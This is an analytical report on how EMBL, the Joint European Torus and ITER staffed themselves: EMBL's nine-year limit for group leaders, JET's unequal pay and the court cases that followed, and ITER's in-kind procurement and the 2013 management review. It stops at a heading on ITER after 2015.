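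*Alumni Impact Report 2017* (Miller and Hadley, 2017) presents a survey that EMBL sent to 3,684 former staff and trainees in 2015. A third replied. Of the former scientific staff, 76 per cent worked in universities or research institutes, and 83 per cent of all respondents lived in countries that belonged to EMBL, were associated with it or planned to join. These figures mix group leaders with former students and postdocs. People with successful careers may also have been keener to reply.

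The report does name five former group or team leaders and their later jobs. Matthias Mann, a German, ran the Max Planck Institute for Biochemistry near Munich, and David Tollervey, who is British, directed a cell biology centre in Edinburgh. The other three worked outside their own countries: Elisa Izaurralde, who was Swiss, in Tübingen, the Australian Francis Stewart in Dresden, and the Italian Giulio Superti-Furga in Vienna. EMBL presumably chose people it was proud of, so these careers show that the system can work well but are weak evidence of its usual results.

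All five went to EMBL member states, three of them to Germany, where EMBL has its headquarters. They all stayed in Europe, but only two returned to their home countries. Superti-Furga, for example, moved from Heidelberg to Vienna rather than back to Italy. A new EMBL survey asks former staff where they lived before EMBL, immediately afterwards and today (EMBL, 2026). If EMBL publishes the answers for group leaders separately, they would show how often the promised return happens.

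Former group leaders have also returned to run EMBL. Tony Hyman, who worked there from 1993 to 1999 and later helped to found a Max Planck institute in Dresden, became Director-General on 31 March 2026 (EMBL, 2026). A previous Director-General, Edith Heard, had left to head the Francis Crick Institute in London, which has a similar system. Paul Nurse, Heard's predecessor at the Crick, told Miller and Hadley that it would give early-career group leaders up to 12 years without a path to tenure. He called this an extension of EMBL's approach, which has a nine-year limit.

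### The case for making people leave, and the costs

EMBL's main argument for the nine-year limit is that it lets the laboratory enter new fields. A laboratory with permanent professors can do so only when it gets more money or someone retires. EMBL has about 80 principal investigators, so a strict limit would free roughly nine posts a year, and even the actual turnover of 25 per cent in five years would free about four. CERN's problem in the 1980s was that hardly anyone left.

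The Nordic EMBL Partnership runs research centres at four Nordic universities on the same pattern of five years plus four. Its paper *The benefits of the "EMBL group leader model"* (2020) argues that a university can take the risk of backing a bold project when it has not committed itself to the person for life, and can close the line of research if it leads nowhere. The paper's best example is Emmanuelle Charpentier, whose work on CRISPR gene editing emerged from the centre in Umeå. She shared a Nobel Prize later in 2020, but by then she had left Sweden and was working in Berlin.

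Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus shared the 1995 Nobel Prize for their search at EMBL for mutations that disrupt the development of fruit fly embryos. They did much of this work around 1980, before Philipson had formalized staff turnover, so their success is better evidence for giving young scientists independence than for making them leave.

A laboratory could give young researchers a group and a budget without limiting their stay, and then keep the best of them. But it would gradually fill up with older scientists and have fewer groups to offer new ones. EMBL's case for a fixed limit depends on that trade-off, and none of its published figures show whether the people who arrive do better work than those who leave would have done.

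The most obvious drawback is that researchers have little time. Iain Mattaj, then Director-General, said in the anniversary magazine that people have to be able to succeed quickly, and that this constrains how EMBL organizes itself. Its PhD students take almost four years on average to submit a thesis, so a group leader's first students are only just finishing when the Scientific Advisory Committee decides on an extension. A group leader who wants to see every student finish before leaving has to take on the last one in about the fifth year. Projects that need eight years of preparation before they yield data are not feasible.

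Group leaders also take expertise with them. Around 2000, Stewart moved to Dresden, as did Kai Simons, a cell biologist who had come to EMBL in 1975. Their whole laboratories and many support staff went too. A former EMBL administrator told Miller and Hadley that the move drastically changed the direction of research at Dresden's technical university. EMBL treats such departures as part of its service to the member states. This is reasonable, since the states fund it, but the Heidelberg laboratory still had to replace people who had worked together for years.

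The effect on families is disputed. EMBL's 2017 notice described the posts as particularly attractive for researchers with families, and the Nordic paper makes a similar claim because people at this stage need stability. Nine years is stable compared with a string of two-year postdoc contracts. But someone who arrives at 34 with a baby has to find a new job at 43, quite possibly in another country, when the child is at school and a partner may have a career in Heidelberg. Neither document discusses that second move. Some good candidates presumably never apply because of it, and EMBL's figures on successful alumni cannot include them.

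The limit is easier to accept for people whom other employers want. A biologist with nine years as a group leader can apply to hundreds of universities and companies, but an accelerator engineer at CERN, where limited-duration contracts have also caused complaints, has far fewer possible employers. The limit is also harder on EMBL's support staff. The human resources post has the same nine-year maximum, though science seems to gain little when an experienced personnel officer has to leave. Doros Panayi of the photo laboratory, who had been there for 22 years, wrote in the anniversary magazine that having EMBL on a CV may carry less prestige for a non-scientist.

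The rule therefore suits research that a small group can finish in a few years with shared equipment, in a field with plenty of other employers. It suits long-lived instruments and databases much less well. Birney, who praises the nine-year rule for bringing in fresh ideas, helped to start Ensembl, a database of genomes that scientists around the world still use. He joined EMBL's bioinformatics institute around 2000 and still leads a research group there, although a strict limit would have required him to leave by about 2010.

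## The Joint European Torus, 1978 to 2000: staff on loan, and two pay scales for the same work

JET's founders expected the laboratory to close after 12 years, so a permanent staff made little sense. Europe's national fusion laboratories were to lend people to the project and take them back when it ended.

JET was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Disagreements about the site and the management structure nearly ended the project in 1977, before governments chose Culham, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) already did fusion research. According to EU Monitor's *Decision 1978/471*, the founding decision took effect in June 1978 and expired at the end of 1999. Three extensions had lengthened the project from the planned 12 years to more than 21. For most of that time, British staff earned much less than colleagues from other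 countries who did the same work.

### One team with several employers

JET's statutes required its members, Euratom and the national fusion organizations, to supply qualified staff. *Eagle and Others v Commission (Staff Regulations)* (2004), a late judgment in the dispute by the Court of First Instance, sets out the rules. UKAEA staff remained UKAEA employees, on its terms of service. The European Commission hired people from the other members as temporary Euratom officials, and their home organizations promised to re-employ them afterwards. People at JET called this a "return ticket". JET paid for both groups from its own budget, and its Director had sole authority over their work.

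Many others worked at JET under contracts with outside companies. They were not officially part of the project team, although some stayed for more than 15 years.

| | UKAEA staff | Euratom staff | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | UKAEA | European Commission | Outside companies |
| Selection | JET's competitions | JET's competitions | Company proposed, JET interviewed and approved |
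| Pay | UKAEA scales | Euratom scales, about twice as high | Hourly pay from the company |
| Job after JET | Right to return to UKAEA | Promise of re-employment at home | None |
| Posts in the 1986 budget | 260 | 165 | 210 |

(The 1986 budget also had 19 posts for people from the Commission's own research directorate.)

Lord Beswick told the House of Lords that British staff at JET were paid half as much as the other Europeans working beside them, and the minister who replied did not dispute it (Hansard, 1987). Physics World's *British workers at JET accept pay deal* (1999) gave the same ratio. The ratio is approximate, and neither source published salary scales.

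Formally, the difference in pay depended on which organization lent a person to JET, not on nationality. In practice, the Commission at first required British nationals to join the UKAEA if JET selected them. It had dropped this requirement by the first court ruling in 1987, and after that a new British applicant could look for another member to act as sponsor, but the change did not help British staff already at JET.

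### The first challenge fails

A group of UKAEA employees at JET asked to become temporary Euratom officials. When the Director refused on the Commission's behalf, they took the Commission and the Council to the European Court of Justice. They argued that the statutes were unlawful because they treated members of the same team differently.

In January 1987, in *Ainsworth v Commission and Council*, the court held that such a difference was permissible only if it was objectively justified. According to the later summary in Eagle, the judges accepted that the real purpose of the rules was to treat people differently depending on who had lent them. But they found this justified by JET's limited life, its exclusive focus on research and the UKAEA's special responsibilities as host. The staff lost, and the Community did not have to pay them anything. They could not try again in an English court,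 because the judges held that only the European court could hear such claims.

(Physics World's 1999 article reported that the European court had found discrimination in the 1980s. It had in fact upheld the arrangement.)

Two months after the ruling, Viscount Davidson defended the arrangement in the Lords for the British government. He said the UKAEA had told its staff that they would remain on its terms, and that they had a right to return to it when JET ended. The first point is a reasonable answer to someone who took the job knowing the salary. The second is weaker, because the better-paid Euratom staff also had a right to return to their home employers. Lord Tordoff suggested that multinational organizations normally pay people of different nationalities at different rates, and Davidson agreed. CERN is a counterexample, since it gives equal pay for equal work.

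### "Resign first"

Some British staff then looked for a way round the ruling. A return ticket from another country's fusion organization might qualify them for a Euratom contract. JET's management anticipated this and in 1987 introduced what staff called the "resign first" rule. Any team member who wanted to change employer had to resign, leave the project and apply again.

The Court of First Instance's *Peter Esmond Stott v Commission of the European Communities* (1996) shows how this worked for one senior scientist. The UKAEA had assigned Stott to JET in 1979, and he had led one of its experimental divisions since 1981. In October 1993 he obtained a letter from Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology offering him re-employment. The Director replied that the letter did not amount to a guarantee. Stott sent a firmer letter in May 1994, but the Director turned him down because of budget difficulties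 and the expected end of JET in 1996. The Commission later added that Stott's post would first have to become vacant, so he would have to compete for it.

JET's head of personnel gave the court an example of the rule's effect. If the Belgian member offered to sponsor two people at JET, one lent by France and the other by the UKAEA, the one lent by France could accept and keep the same post, since the Commission would still be the employer. The one lent by the UKAEA would lose the post by accepting. The UKAEA's own legal adviser had disputed the rule, but the Commission's lawyers upheld it.

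The court saw no justification for this difference and rejected the Commission's interpretation. It also held that Stott's claim for compensation was premature, because the Commission first had to check whether he met the other requirements for a Euratom post.

### Altmann and the settlement of 1999

On the same day in December 1996, the Court of First Instance decided a broader case that Stott had also joined, *Henk Altmann and Margaret Casson v Commission of the European Communities* (1996). The applicants, British UKAEA staff, again asked for Euratom contracts, arguing that the situation had changed since 1987.

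The judges agreed, according to the Court of First Instance's later summary in Eagle. JET had lasted far longer than its founders planned, and the UKAEA now played a smaller part in running it. The UKAEA had also withdrawn its objections to staff leaving for the Commission. An industrial dispute was disrupting the work, and the recruitment system could not achieve its intended purpose. The two groups did comparable work, entered through the same competitions and won promotion on merit alone. The judges therefore held the rules unlawful and dated the discrimination from the second extension in December 1991.

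British staff won on the principle of equal treatment in Altmann, but the court awarded them no damages because it did not consider the breach serious enough.

In October 1998 the Council of the European Union changed JET's statutes so that new staff would stay with their home employers, on those employers' terms, and receive an allowance. This removed the division between British staff and everyone else, but it would have given the team as many pay scales as there were home employers. The change came too late to have much effect because, as the Council told the court in Eagle, JET recruited nobody after it.

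The staff got their money because governments wanted to keep JET running. It was due to close at the end of 1999. The United States had pulled out of the design project for ITER, JET's planned larger successor, in 1998, and the remaining partners were planning a smaller version. Fusion researchers wanted three more years at JET to prepare for it. According to Physics World's *Dispute threatens JET extension* (1999), all 16 participating countries had to sign the new agreement, and some said they would not sign unless the pay case made progress.

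In July 1999 a majority of the 217 British employees voted to accept £16 million from the European Union. Physics World put the expected payments at £70,000 to £100,000 each, although an equal split would give each employee about £74,000.

### The contract workers

The largest award went to people JET had never counted as members of its team. The 13 claimants in *Eagle* were six draughtsmen, three engineers, two physicists, a technician and a maintenance worker. They had worked for outside companies, which JET hired on one-year contracts that it could end at a month's notice. Another 95 people brought a parallel case, *Sanders and Others v Commission (Staff Regulations)*. Both groups asked for the difference between their earnings and those of temporary Euratom officials.

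The claimants relied on the phrase "other personnel" in the original statutes. The project team was to consist of staff from JET's members and "other personnel", and the Commission was supposed to recruit both kinds on temporary contracts, except for UKAEA staff. The Commission had never used the "other personnel" category. It argued that the claimants were employees of its suppliers, had never applied for posts in the team and had known what they were signing.

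JET's own documents weakened this defence. Its 1997 staff plan showed contract workers alongside official team members in almost every department, some with the same job title. Contract workers ran four groups or services, including those for magnets and for remote handling (repairing the machine with robots). At the hearing, the Commission conceded that the claimants' qualifications and experience did not differ fundamentally from the team's.

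In October 2004 the Court of First Instance held that the claimants had in fact belonged to the project team. By hiring them through outside companies, the Commission had misused the procedure and committed serious misconduct. The court ordered it to pay damages, but claims could go back no more than five years, which for the Eagle group meant a start in late 1995 or 1996. Damages also stopped when the person left JET, or at the end of 1999, because the judges thought it too speculative that the Commission would have offered these people further work.

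The parties could not agree on the sums, so the court fixed them in July 2007. According to Monckton Chambers' *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), a notice by the claimants' barristers, the total came to almost £30 million. That is about £275,000 for each of 108 people, nearly four times the average settlement for UKAEA staff. The legal findings explain at least part of the gap. The Commission had broken the statutes in the contract workers' cases, whereas in Altmann it had followed statutes that the court found unlawful.

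Prompted by news of these awards, another 110 former contract workers asked for compensation in February 2009, but a tribunal dismissed their case because they had waited more than five years. On appeal, the General Court rejected their argument that no time limit applied.

### Did unequal pay damage the project?

JET certainly had trouble filling its posts. The figures below come from annual reports that the parties gave to the court in Eagle.

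| | 1986 | 1989 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team posts in the budget | 444 | 470 | not available |
| Project team posts filled | 384 | 383 | 242.5 |
| Contract posts in the budget | 210 | 210 | not available |
| Contract posts filled | 229 | 242 | 255 |

In 1986, 14 per cent of the team's posts were empty, and in 1989, 19 per cent were. In both years JET employed more contract workers than it had budgeted for, and by 1998 they outnumbered the official team.

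Low British salaries may have left some posts empty, but the published totals do not show whether they were the main cause. If they were, most of the vacancies should have been in UKAEA posts rather than Euratom posts, which paid twice as much, and the totals do not separate the two. JET's report for 1981 described continuing difficulty in finding engineers and technicians, with some improvement in recruiting British staff later that year, so there was probably some problem on the British side. But the Commission told the court that JET also turned to contractors when its members did not lend enough people. A laboratory that depends on loans can run short of staff even if it pays them well, because the lenders need good engineers too.

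There is better evidence that morale suffered. Beswick told the Lords in 1987 that morale at Culham was falling, and 206 people signed a petition to the European Parliament in 1990. The Parliament warned in 1991 that differences in pay would cause tension, and in Altmann the court listed the industrial conflict among the things that disrupted JET. Even so, many people stayed. Of the 119 contract workers who petitioned for bonuses in 1997, 62 had been at JET for 10 to 20 years. They may have stayed because they liked the work, but few other employers in Britain needed people who could run a large tokamak.

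There is little evidence that the staffing arrangements harmed JET's technical results. JET started operating on schedule in 1983. By March 1987 it had reached a peak temperature of 140 million degrees, though only for a tiny fraction of a second. In 1997 it produced about 16 megawatts of fusion power, a world record, using roughly 24 megawatts to heat the gas. Near the end of the joint undertaking, the staff used remote handling to replace the divertor, which removes exhaust from the hot gas, without sending anyone into the machine. CORDIS's *JET reports on its success* calls this the main advance of the period. A contract worker had been running remote handling in 1997.

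An equally paid team might have done all this sooner, but there was no second JET with a single pay scale for comparison. A project can also deliver good results while treating some of its staff badly. Still, if JET had lost enough talent to cripple the laboratory, there should be some sign of it in this record.

The settlement and the 2007 award together came to about £46 million before legal fees, or roughly €70 million at the exchange rates of the time. The European Union had set aside about €320 million for JET over the four years to 2002. The Community may still have saved money by paying people unequally, because the Eagle claimants were compensated for about four years at most, although five of them had worked at JET for more than 15 years. The 110 people who came forward in 2009 also lost at first instance.

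The salary dispute was most dangerous to JET's extension, and in the spring of 1999 it could have closed the world's leading fusion experiment. The first ruling had come 12 years earlier, and JET's management had spent some of that time devising rules to stop British staff from changing employer.

### How a loan can raise or lower quality

Candidates for posts at JET entered open competitions, and in many cases the laboratory selected someone first and then found a member to employ them. Some people had never worked for the organization that was supposedly lending them. JET could therefore choose from a wide field, almost like an ordinary employer, and the loan was partly a formality. The statutes set no national quotas, but they did ask for a balance between giving the Director the widest possible authority over selection and keeping the team European, especially in the posts for physicists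 and engineers.

When home laboratories choose which staff to send, the quality of the team depends on how much those laboratories want the shared project to succeed. JET moved towards this system after 1999 under the European Fusion Development Agreement (EFDA). By 2007, under EFDA's secondment rules, the national organizations nominated people for scientific tasks and could also nominate people to operate the machine if the UKAEA agreed. Nobody could unreasonably withhold agreement to an appointment. National laboratories probably had good reason to send capable people to run experiments they had designed, but less reason to send them for routine operation.

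JET's return tickets were supposed to make a temporary post safe to accept and to bring experience back to the national laboratories. They seem to have served the first purpose better than the second. In May 1999, Physics World reported that most of the 100 or so remaining Euratom staff would have left for other EU posts by the end of the year. The Community had offered people a well-paid career, and many of them preferred it to going home. Elena Righi, a JET researcher who arrived in 1995, later became head of Euratom research (World Nuclear News, *As JET's vital role celebrated ... could UK rejoin Euratom in 2028?*). Careers like this are good for the individual and perhaps for European fusion, but they can make national laboratories reluctant to lend good physicists.

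JET's Director supervised everyone in the team, and promotion followed merit. This avoided a common problem with secondment, that a distant home employer may not notice or reward good work. But the Director could not correct the pay gap, so one physicist could earn twice as much as another whom the same manager rated equally. ITER Project Associates, who stay on their home institute's payroll, and any researchers on loan from AI companies would also raise the question of whether colleagues accept different salaries for the same job.

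Control over pay and future posts may also affect loyalty, since staff who expect to return home have a reason to please their employer there. At JET this was a minor problem because all the members wanted the same machine to work, and the staff had few opportunities to favour one country. Loyalty would matter more if staff on loan had to divide money between competing laboratories or judge their home employer's work.

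People on loan take knowledge with them when they leave. That is one purpose of the arrangement, but a complex machine also needs people who remember how it behaves. The official team broke up at the end of 1999, and scientists from other countries then came to JET only for limited periods. Derek Stork, who led one of the heating groups, told Physics World that the programme could become less coherent without a dedicated team. The Director, Martin Keilhacker, thought Europe's fusion programme might become more closely integrated, because countries would have to discuss who did what.

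Under the new system, the UKAEA provided important continuity by taking over the operation of the machine, while the visitors ran experiments on it. By then, JET was organized much more like CERN. It operated until December 2023 and set records for the energy released in a single fusion experiment in 2021 and again in its final months.

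## ITER to 2014: staffing by negotiation, and the review that found the project adrift

At JET, one Director had sole authority over everyone in the project team. The governments that planned its successor, ITER, gave nobody that much authority.

Paul-Henri Rebut, the French physicist who had designed JET, led ITER's design work in the early 1990s. ITER had no organization that could employ staff, so the participating countries lent engineers to offices in Germany, Japan and California, which exchanged drawings by fax. Rebut kept the requirements in his head and refused to work in a more standard way. The United States secured his removal in 1994, according to Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *A Star in a Bottle* (2014). Rebut then told Congress that ITER had too little legal authority and money of its own, and that the countries' representatives cared more about winning work for their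 own teams than about the design. Reviewers still made similar complaints 20 years later.

### The bargain over the site

By December 2003 the negotiators were deadlocked between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in Japan. They settled on Cadarache in June 2005, after Euratom and Japan had agreed on what the loser would get. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) lists the main terms:

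- Euratom would support a Japanese nominee for Director-General.
- Euratom would pass some of the equipment it had to supply to Japanese sources, worth about 10 per cent of construction costs.
- Euratom would accept a larger Japanese share of the staff than Japan's 10 per cent contribution would justify.
- Euratom and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion projects in Japan.

The third promise amounted to a personnel return above 1 for Japan, but the Commission put no number on it. In 2014 the ITER Organization had 565 employees, so 10 per cent would have been about 56 people, and Japan could expect more than that. Euratom alone made the promise, as a political commitment, and the treaty that followed did not oblige ITER to hold a post open until it found a Japanese candidate.

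Japan got the right to name ITER's first Director-General as consolation for losing the site, and the partners later extended the privilege to the second, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The seven partners agreed on a management team in Tokyo on 1 April 2006, more than seven months before they signed the treaty, according to CORDIS's *ITER partners agree on management team*. The first Director-General, Kaname Ikeda, was a civil servant and nuclear engineer, and his chief deputy, Norbert Holtkamp, came from particle accelerators. Neither had a background in plasma physics, the study of the hot gas inside a fusion machine. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the organization had to place contracts and start building. But limiting the search to one country's nominees is a poor way to find the best person for such a difficult job.

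### What the treaty requires

Article 7 of the ITER treaty, whose full text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires the organization to appoint staff on the basis of their qualifications, while taking into account "an adequate distribution of posts among the Members in relation to their ...". Euratom pays 5/11 of the construction costs and the other six Members 1/11 each, so an exactly proportional staff would be about 45 per cent European, with 9 per cent from each of the others. The treaty sets no binding minimum or maximum for any nationality and no penalty for a shortfall.

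ITER's staff consist of direct employees and people seconded from the Members, and each appointment can last up to five years. In the draft staff regulations of 2006, the negotiators expected about half the staff to be direct employees, on renewable contracts, with pay modelled on that of the United Nations. Under the treaty, a seconded engineer counts as an in-kind contribution toward the Member's share, just as a magnet does. This gives Members a reason to lend staff, though not necessarily their best staff.

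Governments have more say over the top posts at ITER than over ordinary ones.

| Decision | Who takes it | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing or replacing the Director-General | Council | All seven Members |
| Management structure and number of staff | Council, on the Director-General's proposal | All seven Members |
| Appointing senior staff | Council, on the Director-General's proposal | Consensus, or failing that six of nine votes |
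| Appointing other staff | Director-General | None, within the staff regulations |

During construction Euratom has three votes and the other Members have one each. Euratom and one other Member can block a senior appointment, as can any four of the others. But every Member can veto the management structure on its own, so a plan to cut the number of top posts needs the consent of the governments whose nationals hold them. Japan likewise could veto the replacement of a Japanese Director-General.

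In practice, the governments divided the top posts more strictly than the treaty required. Bernard Bigot, a French research administrator who became Director-General in 2015, wrote that year in the Nature article *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* that deputy directors-general from each Member each ran one large department and also officially represented their governments. This came close to a quota for the most senior posts. It was also hard to reconcile with Article 7, which forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and a department head who represents a country will find it awkward to tell that country that its factory is late.

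### A machine made by other people's contractors

The negotiators planned for the Members to provide more than 80 per cent of the construction resources in kind. They divided the machine into about 90 packages and allocated them among the Members, each of which wanted its companies to learn how to make advanced components.

For each package, the central ITER Organization writes the technical specifications and signs an agreement with a Domestic Agency, the body through which a Member supplies its contribution. The agency then invites bids, chooses a company and pays it. The company answers to the agency, which is legally independent of the ITER Organization. Yet the ITER Organization is responsible for the overall design, the international schedule, compliance with safety rules and the assembly of the machine. In 2015 the ITER Organization and the seven agencies employed about 2,000 people,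 probably fewer than a third of them in the central organization.

The vacuum vessel, an 8,000-tonne, ring-shaped chamber, is a good example of what can go wrong. Seven of its nine sectors come from Europe and two from South Korea. The contractors use different techniques and tolerances, and each has to prove its methods separately, for instance by building its own mock-ups.

The design called for welds on certain features of the vessel, but the Europeans decided to use bolts, which were cheaper. Europe pays for its own sectors, so it benefits from the saving. The central organization then had to make sure the whole vessel would still fit together. In 2013 this was the job of a design integration team led by the engineer Stefano Chiocchio, who had 28 people to look after a machine with ten million parts.

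Suppose the team finds a conflict, and a third Member has to alter a neighbouring component to make room for the bolts. That Member's agency may already have a contract with a manufacturer, who will charge for the change. The agency will want to know why it should pay so that Europe can save money. The ITER Organization cannot order it to pay, and Bigot's predecessors had no reserve fund to cover the bill. The Director-General is responsible for the quality of components and could refuse the bolted sector, but then assembly would have to wait for a new one. The work can move to another Member only if the Members concerned agree. The dispute can go to the Council, but it normally meets twice a year, and the governments on both sides sit on it.

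Chiocchio's team therefore had to rely mostly on persuasion. Bigot wrote that the "almost endless to-and-fro" between the centre, the Members and their suppliers had already cost ITER tens of millions of euros.

The same weakness made it hard to change suppliers. The United States is building the central solenoid, a column of magnets in the middle of the machine, with superconducting cable from Japan. The magnet has to survive 60,000 pulses, but Japanese samples sent for testing in 2010 degraded after 6,000. Officials at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American contribution, found a company in New Jersey whose sample did well in 2012, and urged the Japanese to buy from it. The Japanese refused and twisted their own cable more tightly, and it passed after more than two years of discussions and trials. A manager with a single budget would probably have bought the American cable,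 but Japan's decision was reasonable for Japan, which had joined partly to gain this kind of expertise.

In another case, Europe's agency wanted to save money by making the concrete slab under the reactor half as thick as the design specified. The French nuclear regulator judged this unsafe. ITER's engineers designed an extra structure to spread the weight, and Chiocchio needed six months to find space for it among components whose positions were already set.

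### Who stayed and who left

Khatchadourian visited ITER in the late summer of 2013 and found morale very low. Important technical staff had left, and others had taken "stress leave". Many engineers and physicists blamed the delays on how ITER was organized and managed rather than on the physics. One scientist connected with the project described widespread fear and efforts at many levels to hide problems. Khatchadourian gives no figures for departures, so it is hard to tell whether ITER was losing people faster than other large construction projects.

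ITER had still attracted experienced people, and some stayed through years of trouble. Chiocchio had joined in 1993 after contract work at JET. Jens Reich, a senior member of the integration team, had gone from developing washing machines to building a large fusion device in Germany before coming to ITER. One physicist had feared that the machine would never work. He later said he expected to spend his whole career at ITER before seeing a decent plasma, and that this did not bother him. The machine seems to have been the main attraction, as it was at CERN.

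Osamu Motojima, the Japanese plasma physicist who had succeeded Ikeda in 2010, thought morale suffered partly because the work was relentless and partly because most employees could not see the construction site from their windows. He expected attitudes to change when large components began to arrive.

### The Madia assessment

The treaty requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. The Council appointed the firm of William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge, to carry out the third. According to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), two other Americans worked with him: Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of energy.

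The treaty requires assessors to judge whether ITER's management is sound, and in particular whether it is effective and uses its staff efficiently. They work from ITER's records, have full access to its staff and books, and report only to the Council. Madia's team reported in October 2013.

The Council let only a few senior managers and council members see the report. Robert Iotti, an American nuclear engineer who became the Council's chairman in January 2014, told Science that members had feared a leak. He said that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might take the report to mean that the project was a major failure, according to The Dragon's Tales' repost of the story, *ITER Fusion Project Gets Slammed by Review* (2014). The New Yorker soon published the executive summary anyway. ITER never officially published the full report, so outsiders have the team's conclusions but little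 of the evidence behind them.

The assessors wrote that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". They called its leadership weak and its decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented", and found that the central staff had not seen their own success as dependent on that of the Domestic Agencies. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes their criticism that ITER lacked a strong project management culture and was too academic, which led to long debates and slow progress. They also concluded that many of the best ideas went unheard.

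ITER could have debated too much and still failed to hear good ideas if its engineers argued freely over technical details but were afraid to give their managers bad news. That would fit what Khatchadourian heard.

These criticisms mainly concern how ITER used its staff. Long debates among researchers may do little harm at EMBL, where each group leader can pursue a separate idea, but ITER's engineers had to agree on one design. The assessors also wanted different leaders, with experience of managing large projects and "sensitivity to the international nature of ITER".

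The reviewers made 11 recommendations. Motojima responded to many of them at a meeting in Washington in December 2013. The table combines the plans in his *Status Report of the ITER Project* (Motojima, 2013) with what *Physics Today* reported in June 2014.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Speed up the choice of a new Director-General | The Council planned to choose one by the end of 2014 |
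| Cut the number of senior managers by at least half | Motojima first planned 30 per cent fewer directorates; the Council then accepted the full cut |
| Create a "project culture" | Motojima promised to measure it and hold leaders accountable |
| Strengthen systems engineering | Motojima gave the task to two chief engineers |
| Align the interests of central staff and Domestic Agencies | The two sides agreed in May 2014 on how to cooperate better |
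| Produce a realistic schedule | Motojima promised a long-term schedule by June 2015 |
| Reduce bureaucracy | Motojima planned to simplify approvals, including those for hiring |

Madia's team also asked for a stronger nuclear safety culture, and urged the Council to behave like a board of directors and take action.

### How Motojima and the Council replied

Motojima told Physics Today that he agreed with all the recommendations, including the one to replace him. But in his December plan he put the new project culture under the Director-General's control and asked the Council to give the Director-General more authority. He acknowledged that ITER had met only about 52 per cent of its reference milestones between August 2012 and August 2013.

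Some of his changes did not obviously help. He dismissed the head of magnets, an outspoken veteran of 26 years, and merged the design integration team's work with that of other divisions. Chiocchio lost his title but told Khatchadourian that he was still doing "exactly the same work".

The Council agreed with the findings in November 2013, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It held a special session in February 2014. The ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014) reports that the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, including changes to its own work. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. Iotti said the difference since then was the Council's attitude.

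Motojima said that he had not always been free to appoint the best-qualified people to key posts, whatever their nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always been free to do so, but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

The treaty supports Iotti on ordinary posts, which the Director-General fills alone. For senior posts, Motojima could only propose a candidate for the Council to appoint. He could have proposed the strongest candidate each time and let the governments vote against them. But he also needed those governments to deliver their components, so fighting over each appointment might have done him more harm than good. Neither Motojima nor Iotti gave Physics Today an example of a good candidate who was passed over.

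### Reviews of the European and American contributions

The European Parliament commissioned the consultants Ernst & Young to study Fusion for Energy, the European Domestic Agency in Barcelona. As Research Professional News reported in *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013), the consultants called the agency's decision-making "cumbersome" and "ill-adapted". They concluded that the agency had not been fit for operation when it became independent of the European Commission in 2007. They also mentioned a lack of political support and alienation from fusion researchers.

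This matters when judging the central organization because Europe had the largest share of the work, and even a stronger Director-General at Cadarache would have had to wait for decisions from Barcelona. The agency's estrangement from researchers is also a serious problem, because few people outside the field understand the equipment it buys.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the American contribution to ITER, mainly its costs and schedules rather than staffing. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) compared the Department of Energy's estimates with good practice and drew on interviews with ten experts. The expected cost had risen from $1.122 billion to $3.915 billion, and the completion date had moved from 2013 to 2032, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*.

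GAO judged the department's own estimates fairly good, but the department could not commit to a cost or date, partly because ITER's international schedule was unreliable. American managers had only partial influence over that schedule. GAO had warned in 2007 that management problems at the ITER Organization might delay the project and raise American costs. It now criticized the department for sending ITER position papers and suggestions rather than formal proposals for fixing the schedule. Members such as the United States could complain about weak management at the ITER Organization while doing less than they could to correct it.

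### Sharing out the blame

Motojima and his managers deserve some of the blame. ITER was missing its milestones, staff were afraid to speak openly, and one council member told Khatchadourian that the leadership was "rotten". But ITER had already changed its leaders in 2010, when costs were rising and the schedule was slipping. Motojima, a plasma physicist, replaced Ikeda, a civil servant, and the same problems continued. Rebut, a brilliant designer with no patience for diplomacy, had complained of weak authority and national rivalry long before either of them. These three very different leaders ran into similar trouble, so the job itself is probably badly designed.

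In-kind supply explains more. The disputes over the vessel, the solenoid and the slab all arose because the Member that paid for a part had different interests from the organization that had to make it fit. Dividing a machine among many suppliers does not always lead to such disputes. The institutes that supply CERN's detectors want them to work because their own physicists will use them, and CERN controls most of the money for the accelerator. ITER's Members wanted industrial experience as well as a finished machine, and nobody at the centre had the power or money to settle their quarrels. Mistakes were also harder to correct at ITER because, for safety reasons, engineers often cannot drill into the finished walls of the nuclear building.

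Bigot concluded that the main problem had been the lack of a clear authority over the whole project. As a new Director-General who had just bargained for more power, he had an obvious reason to think so. But Rebut had made much the same complaint in 1994, and Madia's team, which had no such motive, also found that nobody took responsibility for key decisions.

There is less evidence against the national allocation of posts. It consists mostly of Motojima's complaint, the reservation of the top job for Japan, and the double role of the deputy directors-general. These concern a few senior people, and there is little sign that national balancing kept good engineers out of ordinary posts. The allocation probably did most harm by bringing the Members' disagreements into the organization that was supposed to resolve them.

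ITER would have missed its first targets even if it had been well run. The original estimate of about $5 billion was meant to divide the work among the Members, and it left out real manufacturing costs. The design was also unfinished when construction began. The Department of Energy said the American estimates rose partly because the designs had become more detailed.

In-kind supply without a strong central authority therefore seems to have done the most damage, followed by weak managers and then the sharing out of posts. A larger or better staff would have helped Chiocchio find more conflicts in the design, but he would still have had no power to settle them. Bigot made full authority over the project a condition of taking the job, and the Council appointed him in March 2015.

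## ITER since 2015: reform, complaints about working conditions, and today's workforce

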